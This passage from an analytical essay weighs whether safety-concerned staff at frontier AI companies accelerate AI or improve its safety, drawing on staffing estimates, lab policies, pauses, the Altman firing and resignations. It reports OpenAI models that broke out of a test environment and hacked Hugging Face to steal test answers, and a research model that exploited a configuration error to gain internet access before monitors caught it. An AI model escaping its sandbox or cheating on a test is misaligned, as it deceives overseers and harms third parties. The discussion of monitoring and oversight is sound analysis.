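None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers examined contained a truly new idea, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Most of the AI solutions combined or adjusted published methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a stricter test of invention, in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. That paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the technique's benefit, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

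This evidence suggests that AI has reduced what an ordinary engineer adds and increased what an exceptional researcher adds. People who mostly carry out other people's plans now compete with cheap AI, while someone who picks the right problem can have dozens of agents work on it at once. In the low case, lowering q from 1.5 to 0.3 for 30 ordinary engineers cuts the saving from 2.6 days to half a day, and raising q to 5 for 30 people with excellent judgement increases the saving to nine days. These values of q are guesses, but the direction of each change seems right. A junior capabilities job taken for career capital therefore probably does less to speed up AI than it did in 2020.

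The change affects safety staff in the same way. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. But if agents can do much of both safety and capabilities research, the ratio of staff between the two becomes less important than how the company divides its chips. A safety-concerned employee who persuades a company to move 1 per cent of its research computing to safety may then achieve more than she could with her own research.

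Nobody knows which side automation will help more. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope AI systems will find new ways to align their successors, while many safety experts fear that alignment won't keep up with everything else. OpenAI acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

### What data would settle the size

A good headcount would narrow the estimate more than anything else, because N is the input that matters most. Each frontier company knows who works on which team and when they joined, but not which of them were safety-concerned. An outside researcher could ask staff in an anonymous survey how much worry about catastrophe affected their choice of job, who or what encouraged them to apply, and what they would otherwise have done. The answers would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the whole flow. The survey would have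 to include people who have left, because they may differ from those who stayed.

Productivity is harder to measure, but pay gives a rough idea. If safety-concerned capabilities staff earn twice as much as their colleagues, the company probably thinks they are worth about twice as much. Pay understates the contribution of people who accepted less money because they believed in the company's mission. To estimate r, a company could check where the runners-up for a sample of jobs work now. If most of them joined a competitor, the hires added to the industry even though the company could easily have filled the jobs without them.

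Departures could help to estimate b, as well as the value of the most influential people. When a team loses several members at once, researchers can compare its later progress with that of similar teams that lost nobody. The group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic would be the most interesting example, but OpenAI was also gaining money, chips and new staff at the time, so researchers can't tell from its later progress how much the departures slowed it. Smaller departures from teams at large companies would allow fairer comparisons, if the companies kept records of what each team contributed to the next model.

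Any estimate for 2026 or later also needs to show how much of the work AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and proposes metrics for tracking the extent of automation and its effects. It calls for data on, among other things, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, which is the question the staff-ratio argument tries to answer by counting people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so this question is getting harder to answer from outside.

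## What safety-concerned staff have changed from inside

People who recommend these jobs expect safety-concerned employees to make changes that wouldn't have happened without them. It is hard to establish whether they have, because a company that becomes more careful may be responding to a government, a competitor or an accident.

### Rules for dangerous models

In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy that defined levels of danger and listed the safeguards the company had to have at each level before going further. OpenAI adopted a similar framework on 18 December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

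Safety-concerned people founded and ran Anthropic, so they clearly deserve credit for its policy. It is less clear that the other two companies needed its example, because governments were also interested in such policies. Before Britain hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, its government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described companies setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if their safeguards weren't ready.

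The idea also spread to companies that presumably employ far fewer safety-concerned people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds plans for protecting model weights in the policies of eleven companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Emirati firm G42. Anthropic's example probably sped up the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks by some months and influenced their design, but both companies would probably have had something similar by the end of 2024.

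Some safety staff had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that the plan was for companies to study the long-term risks and commit to responses, which legislators would then use as a template. When OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, he called its opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. The governor vetoed that bill, but the plan partly worked, because another California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

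The policies have had a weaker effect on the companies' decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject them. Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever competitors did, but the company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might already have reached a level at which OpenAI's rules required it to pause their development.

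The framework did make a difference a few weeks later, on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. Without a threshold written down in advance, staff would have had to argue about whether Astra was dangerous enough to need extra monitoring.

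### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

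During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, its models had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before public release.

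It is unclear how much of this was due to safety-concerned staff. OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out. OpenAI's head of safety systems had left in July, when the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI denies this. So the company slowed down just after its safety teams had apparently lost some independence. The attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed legislators and regulators, is a more obvious cause.

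Safety staff probably still made the September pause possible. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning and inspect its internal activity, and both methods owe a lot to safety research. According to The Next Web, the earlier breakout had gone on for months before anyone noticed. Better monitoring let the company detect a reason to pause, though it couldn't force the company to do so.

Safety-concerned staff may have delayed AI by about two days through the two pauses, compared with the earlier estimate that they sped it up by about nine days over three years. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they halted half of OpenAI's progress, and OpenAI accounts for a third of progress at the frontier, they delayed the industry by about four days, or two if safety staff deserve half the credit. These fractions are invented. The true delay could be longer, because some work stayed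 on hold after the first pause, or shorter, if OpenAI's researchers used the time well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

Monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If half of OpenAI's research computing needs monitoring, about 9 per cent less is left for research. If chips account for 0.7 of research effort, as in the earlier model with b at 0.3, research slows by about 6 per cent, or roughly three weeks a year at that one company. Safety staff who find ways to monitor with less computing power would reduce this delay, but they would also make it easier for the company to monitor everything.

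### Research and training on frontier models

The argument that safety researchers need access to the strongest models is partly right. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment on how weak models can supervise stronger ones, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. Outsiders can pay to use Claude, so they could probably have run much of this experiment. But testing the result on full-sized models, where it didn't hold up cleanly, was much easier inside a frontier company.

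Safety-concerned staff probably deserve some credit for the choice to test AI agents on the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than people. A company that cared only about its products would also want to know whether agents can do research, but it would have had less reason to test them on that problem.

Individual influence is easier to see in Claude's constitution. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026 and uses it to train its general-access models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety first when Claude's aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, and explains why. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic because he was worried about AI risk, wrote significant parts.

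Anthropic would have given Claude some rules without either of them, since every frontier company has to decide how its models should behave. OpenAI had published its own rules in 2024. But the constitution's emphasis on oversight and its long explanations probably reflect the people who wrote it, and a few writers can influence how a model behaves with millions of users. It is much harder to tell whether their version made Claude safer. To find out, Anthropic would have to train otherwise identical models on different constitutions and compare their behaviour when the stakes are high.

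### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. This attempt to control a frontier company from inside failed within a week. The four directors who removed him included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and two outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They had full legal authority to fire him because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and its board had no duty to maximise profits.

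But the company couldn't operate without its staff. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned five days after his removal, under pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025).

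Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Kokotajlo, who described all three as focused on the safety of advanced AI, told Goldman that their removal "sort of sealed the deal". The attempt to remove Altman therefore left safety-concerned people with less power than if they had done nothing, at least in the short run. It is an imperfect test of their influence, because the board's stated complaint was about honesty and the directors explained themselves badly. If the board had told employees what it knew, more of them might have stayed on its side.

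### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team four months before the board crisis. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the four years, but reportedly never provided it. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

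Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team would have received less than 20 per cent of its computing power over time, because the 20 per cent was a fixed amount and AI companies' computing power grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had one unit of computing power in the first year and tripled it each year after that. Over four years it would have had 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. The team would have received 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total, which is 2 per cent. Since OpenAI wouldn't give even that much to its best-known safety project, it was unlikely to give more to a less prominent one.

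Safety staff kept leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of advanced AI remained. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks. Kokotajlo had himself left in frustration, but his estimate fits the public list of departures.

Some of the team's members moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could continue similar projects, and Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. In December 2023 the team had published a paper on how weak models can supervise stronger ones, the same problem that Claude agents studied in Anthropic's 2026 experiment. The researchers produced useful work, but they failed to get OpenAI to give safety a fixed share of its resources.

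### What people achieved by leaving

OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred former employees from criticising the company, ended because people refused to accept them. Kokotajlo declined to sign when he left, although he thought it would cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the practice after press reports and public outcry in May 2024. This is one of the clearest cases of safety-concerned people changing a company. Because the agreements were secret, they might have lasted for years if no one had been willing to lose the money.

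Kokotajlo said he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and didn't regret joining, though he wished he had left sooner. His best-documented success there came from resigning, which helped end the company's non-disparagement agreements. That change allowed later employees to describe what they had seen, though it didn't make any model safer.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in the autumn of 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In an essay in The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and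 that these get larger as the models get more capable. He wanted frontier companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for this. But he wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time even to consider big changes. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies. His account is a serious problem for the theory that staff can improve safety from inside, because he had a recognised safety job, long experience and regular contact with launches. But he is one person, and other safety staff may have had more success.

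OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had finished a pause two days before the essay appeared. It had also named aviation and nuclear power as examples for its safety cases to follow a few days earlier, so it shared at least part of his aim. But the reply didn't address his complaint that staff had no time to change how the company works.

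### What gives an employee leverage

A company has a reason to agree to a safety team's demand when refusing would cost more than agreeing. Suppose the team's departure would cost the company $50 million in lost work and bad publicity, and the team is 40 per cent likely to leave if refused. The expected cost of refusing is then $20 million. That might be enough to persuade the company to improve its testing, but not to postpone a launch if the delay would cost $500 million.

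What a company stood to lose by agreeing or refusing explains much of the record. OpenAI would lose almost nothing by dropping its exit agreements, and keeping them had become embarrassing. Giving the safety team a fixed share of its computing power was far more expensive, and losing that team wouldn't delay the next product. Altman's dismissal put most of the company at risk, so the employees who wanted him back had enormous leverage.

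Having many safety-concerned staff helps most when they act together. The staff who supported Altman threatened to leave together and already had somewhere to go, which made the threat believable. The safety staff who left in 2024 were, in Kokotajlo's words, "individually giving up". A company can cope with losing 14 people over several months more easily than losing them on one day, and each departure leaves fewer people who could join a later threat.

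Senior employees can see problems early and reach the people who make decisions, but Leike and Sutskever were very senior and still didn't get their way. Formal authority is more dependable than influence. Under OpenAI's 2026 monitoring rules, safety, security and research staff receive serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They don't have to persuade an executive first. An executive could presumably overrule them, but would have to do so openly.

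Staff with rare skills also have leverage, because the company would struggle to replace them. But the harder an engineer is to replace, the more her ordinary work speeds the company up, which is a problem if she fears faster AI.

Legal protection makes it safer for staff to raise concerns, but it doesn't require anyone to listen. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI had already created an anonymous hotline for concerns. The company controlled that hotline, however. California's 2026 law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This covers many safety staff but few people on training teams. Even safety staff face some uncertainty about what they may share. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive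 information, and outsiders can't tell whether this was ordinary discipline.

### A few people in an unwilling company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks safety staff can be useful even with almost no leverage. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company in a hurry that claims to care about AI risk but doesn't take the danger of misaligned AI seriously, though ten of its employees do. Those ten can gather evidence of the danger, put basic safeguards in place and do alignment research, as long as letting them do this is easier than firing them. Their measures therefore have to require few resources and cause little trouble for anyone else.

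He thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk from that company, especially if researchers elsewhere developed methods for them to use. If he is right, the first few safety staff at a company matter far more than later ones. In a comment, he or a colleague who shared his view made an exception for Anthropic, because so many people there would already put reasonable safeguards in place that one more would add much less.

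Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, objected that "approximately zero" useful measures can be adopted without disrupting other people's work. Large companies run complicated systems, and people who have just got something working don't want to risk breaking it. He later acknowledged that the team could probably monitor some of the company's AI systems after the fact without much disruption. He also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

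They also disagreed about resources. Shlegeris imagined the group having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. A proportional share for ten people in a research staff of 1,000 would be 1 per cent, but Shah guessed they would get 0.3 per cent, because the company would think their work less useful than other people's. He still thought a team could do useful safety work with that much. Other commenters worried that the company might keep information from the group, or stop hiring people who caused this kind of trouble.

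The argument is plausible, but it describes an imagined company. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of it, because when the company suddenly wanted more monitoring, it could use methods that safety researchers had already developed. That experience also suggests that the ten may have to wait for an accident before anyone lets them do much.

### Influence from capabilities jobs

Nearly all the successes so far came from people whose job was safety or who led a company. Advisers have also suggested that safety-concerned engineers on ordinary teams can make a company more careful, but much less evidence supports this. Nobody appears to have documented a case of a safety-concerned engineer on a capabilities team stopping or delaying a dangerous release.

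Some of this influence would be invisible from outside. If Shah is right that most safeguards make someone's work harder, a sympathetic engineer on a training team could accept the inconvenience and persuade her colleagues to do the same. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, research staff help decide whether to pause. But these are small contributions to safeguards that other people design, and a company can also order its engineers to cooperate.

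The largest known use of employee power at a frontier company was the letter demanding Altman's return, and the employees who signed it prevailed over directors who worried about safety. Engineers whose skills a company badly needs have leverage, but there is no reason to assume they will use it to promote caution. A few safety-concerned people among hundreds of colleagues would have found it very hard to change the outcome.

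The founders of Anthropic are the best counterexample. Several had done capabilities work at OpenAI, and the skills and reputations they gained there helped them start a company that could write its own safety policy and have competitors notice. But they gained this influence by leaving OpenAI to build a competitor, which very few engineers can do and which added another frontier company to the race.

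## The arguments for leaving and for staying

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought a different frontier company could be more careful. At least three people who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 have since warned that competition between frontier companies is making AI more dangerous. In October, Yoshua Bengio asked others to leave too. Many people at Anthropic agree with much of what those who left say about the danger, but have stayed.

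### Bengio's appeal

Bengio addressed his appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He writes that for years he avoided thinking about the harm his research could do. He told himself that the dangers were remote and that somebody would find a solution in time. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT that AI was much further along than he had assumed, while nobody knew how to control it. He doesn't condemn people who stay at the companies, and he grants that their access gives them a chance to do good, but he asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of the effort.

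Much of the appeal is about the excuse that the race leaves the companies no choice. About a week earlier, Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given the UN Security Council similar warnings, and Altman had said that we have a choice. Bengio thinks the companies' leaders don't act as if they believe this. They argue that China must not build the most advanced AI first, and each company claims that only it would use such AI morally. He rejects these arguments because he thinks no company, and neither the US nor China, is ready to build it safely.

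A defender of Anthropic could answer that some companies are closer to being ready than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe is 50 per cent likely if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 30 per cent likely if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls from 50 to 40 per cent. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this adds ten percentage points to the risk whichever company wins, the overall risk returns to 50 per cent. So Bengio's case can hold even if some companies are less dangerous than others, but only if the extra hurry does at least as much harm as the extra care does good. He doesn't estimate either.

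### Three people who left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon gave up a job making models stronger, having done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed how much is at stake. He said people at Anthropic understand it but think they have to win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a gamble that nobody should launch from inside a private company. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made easier. He thought preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

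Coxon left the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but Stanciuc notes that he never called it fake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when he resigned, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners in the future.

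Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. He also thinks competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. But he chose METR for a more specific reason, which concerns the pace of AI progress. He would count it as a win if progress merely stayed at today's pace, and he is optimistic that engineers can build the tools to manage this. He thinks political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together.

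Benton doubts that the political will can develop while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. At METR he wants to help show that independent checks are possible. A company's employees can't fully do this safety work, however good their access, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself.

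*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest argument that Anthropic itself sped up AI. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, did reinforcement learning research on models that use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He believes Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be better off if people who understood the risks were developing AGI. But he argues that this belief gives anyone who holds it an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

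He thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. In his view, Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same. He thinks it also helped Chinese developers through distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's.

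Zarkesh doesn't estimate how large these effects were, and he can't know what the other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Pressure on competitors and distillation both work through other companies, so an estimate based on the number of people Anthropic hired would leave them out. If he is right, safety-concerned people may have sped up AI more by making Anthropic a strong competitor than by their work there.

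Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic has an incentive to distrust its competitors. It justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so thinking better of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to defend. He regards it as an act of good faith that OpenAI recently decided to publish its models' perplexity losses, closely guarded figures that measure how well the models predict text. He admits that a limit based on this measure might also suit OpenAI commercially.

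Still, Zarkesh doesn't tell his former colleagues to resign. He credits Anthropic with embedding external evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. He urges his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, which they could do without quitting, and wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

Bengio and Zarkesh both say they didn't recognise the extent of their motivated reasoning at the time. That gives employees good reason to distrust their own excuses, but people who leave have motives too. Someone who has given up a well-paid job would like to believe that the job was harmful, and Zarkesh became more convinced of this during three months of conversations with people outside Anthropic. His account is more useful for what he saw, such as the company's reluctance to risk falling behind, than for judging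 whether the world would be better without Anthropic.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025, Carlsmith defended taking a job at Anthropic while agreeing with most of what the leavers would later say. He thinks there is a double-digit probability that the technology frontier AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in this. He doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan, or that any private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might do it anyway.

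He considers several objections to working at Anthropic, the first being that the company does more harm than good. He thinks it probably does more good, though he is less sure than he would like. A frontier company can study the strongest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. The AI industry also seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds in a footnote that this comparison has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He accepts that its researchers have sped up capabilities in the past, for instance through Amodei's work on early GPT models.

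Carlsmith says his decision doesn't depend on Anthropic's overall effect. By default, a new employee pushes the company further in the direction it is already going, but a particular job can push the other way. He thinks people such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, are right to work there even if the company does harm. This is a good defence of many safety jobs, but someone on a pretraining team, whose work pushes in the same direction as the company's, has to make the stronger claim that Anthropic is good for the world.

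Another objection is that people should work to restrain AI development, and that they can do this better from outside the companies, which will resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but points out that most plans for a pause use the time to make AI safe, so somebody has to work on that too. He thinks companies can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger, though he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do this when doing so would badly damage its business. Anthropic's conduct since then partly supports both his caution and his hope. It dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally, but later delayed a large training run.

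Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many people who worry about AI safety. This could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave other organisations short of talent. He calls it a real concern and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet", because he thinks his particular work is notably more useful at Anthropic. That reason doesn't apply to an engineer who could do similar work at a nonprofit or a government institute.

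Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He expects confidential information, social pressure and lack of time to restrict him somewhat as well, and says he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as much as he wants. He was already a well-known writer, and a junior engineer would probably find it much harder to get the same terms.

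Carlsmith says he is lucky to have published many of his views before taking the job, which could distort them, and he plans to stay in contact with people who disagree with Anthropic. He doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. He also intends to live so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. One reader of his LessWrong post thought this didn't go far enough, arguing that someone who assesses Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if the assessment suggests that further training is unsafe. That seems right, because a person who can afford a large loss may still badly want to avoid it.

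The last objection is that Carlsmith's joining will make people trust Anthropic too much. He wrote the essay partly to prevent this. He says he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical employee, and might push harder for regulation. But few new employees publish several thousand words about their disagreements with the company, so outsiders usually see only that another person who worries about AI has chosen to work there.

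Carlsmith also considers whether his job would help much even if Anthropic is good for the world. The greatest danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't prevent that. He gives this objection some weight, but thinks AI could also cause a catastrophe while obeying badly written instructions, and that many cases will fall somewhere between obedience and disobedience.

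One commenter, Greg Colbourn, said Carlsmith's essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. But someone can consistently think that every company should stop and still take a useful job while none of them does. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make that right. The essay doesn't specify any. An employee who hasn't decided on such conditions in advance can always find a reason to put off the decision until the next model.

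### Strengthening the best company

In June 2026 Andreas Kirsch called on people to strengthen the company with the best governance. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it seems better for an organisation with strong internal checks to do it. This argument could justify far more jobs than Carlsmith's defence of particular roles, because a company needs good engineers and salespeople to stay ahead.

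One problem is that good governance may not last. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that OpenAI once attracted talent with its nonprofit structure, and that Anthropic now attracts people by talking about safety while lobbying against regulation. Zarkesh disagrees about the lobbying and praises Anthropic's work with politicians. But the OpenAI example is strong, because the nonprofit board tried to remove Altman and failed. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that Anthropic's investors couldn't fire Amodei directly, since an independent trust controlled most board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

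People also disagree about which company is best. *The Singularity Paradox* describes a series of companies, from OpenAI to Anthropic to xAI, each founded to stop an earlier one from winning. If a thousand engineers follow Kirsch's advice but split evenly between three companies, they strengthen all three and make the race faster. The advice works only if most people choose the same company and its lead lets it slow down. Zarkesh's experience suggests that a leading company may be reluctant to give up its lead.

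Even the best company may not be good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands, a unique governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He thinks the company looks good to people who believe that AI safety mainly requires competence and care, because it can provide both. People who think the technical problem is much harder see a careful company as only somewhat less likely to fail. Whether to strengthen Anthropic therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is and partly on how well the company is run.

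### Whether leaving undoes joining

An engineer who quits a training team leaves her code and methods behind. If her presence added the equivalent of half a worker for three years, the company keeps that year and a half of extra work. It loses only what she would have added in future, and that loss shrinks as her replacement learns the job. Someone who regrets joining therefore limits the harm more by leaving early.

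The effect of her leaving also depends on where she goes. If she moves to a competitor, the industry loses almost nothing, and the competitor may gain knowledge it lacked. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he took his skills out of the industry only when he left Anthropic.

Bengio's appeal may not slow AI much, because it is aimed at people who "truly prioritize safety", and many of them have safety jobs. Suppose 100 people leave, of whom 20 did capabilities work and 80 did safety work. With the earlier model's middle-case inputs, losing the 20 slows the industry by about 15 hours a year. If the companies had 400 safety staff and the 80 are only 70 per cent as effective outside, the world loses 6 per cent of the work those 400 people did. If the 80 are more effective outside, the world gains. These numbers are invented, but the direct effect on AI's pace seems too small to justify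 the appeal, which would have to rest on better work outside, on political effects, or on the belief that it is wrong to take part.

The people who remain may also be less cautious, since pessimists are more likely to resign. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the people most likely to complain are often the first to leave a declining organisation. This applies to training teams as well as safety teams. Coxon was worried enough to resign from his team, and his replacement is probably less worried, since the job would hardly appeal to anyone who agreed with him.

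The best evidence for leaving is the attention a resignation can attract. According to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within about 48 hours, Fortune (2026) reports, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, though he had already called for AI regulation. These reactions are stronger evidence that Coxon got politicians to talk about AI than that he changed what they will do.

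People probably believed him partly because leaving cost him money. He quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he couldn't profit by exaggerating the power of its technology. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for this but argued that his message could have been more useful. Axios reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial stake in the industry.

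Safety staff who stayed at Anthropic made Coxon's warning more credible. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible competitors.

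The head of a company's alignment research is harder to dismiss than someone who worked there for four months. Hubinger and Marks also showed that employees can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, at least at Anthropic. But they were responding to Coxon's resignation, and might not have written anything that week without it. The resignation and their decision to stay probably had more effect together than either would have had alone.

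Employees can also speak out together without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and the race was still going when Coxon quit.

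The effect of public resignations may fade as they become more common. Months before Coxon, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic. According to Gizmodo, he was proud of his work but said that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". A person can also publicly resign from a company only once, and what they know about it soon goes out of date. Someone who stays keeps learning and can still resign later if they see something worse, but this is a good reason to wait only if they really would leave.

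### Where else they could work

Someone who leaves a frontier company can still work on AI safety. The table describes general tendencies, and individual employers differ a lot.

| Employer | Access to frontier AI | Pay | Room for new staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Can be deep, but usually depends on the companies' consent | Usually lower, and no shares | Small teams that need experienced people |
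| Government institutes | Can include unreleased models | Limited by public budgets | Can grow quickly with political support |
| Safety nonprofits | Mostly models that anyone can use | Varies widely | Depends on a few large funders |
| Universities | Public models and little computing power | Often the lowest, especially for students | Few permanent posts |

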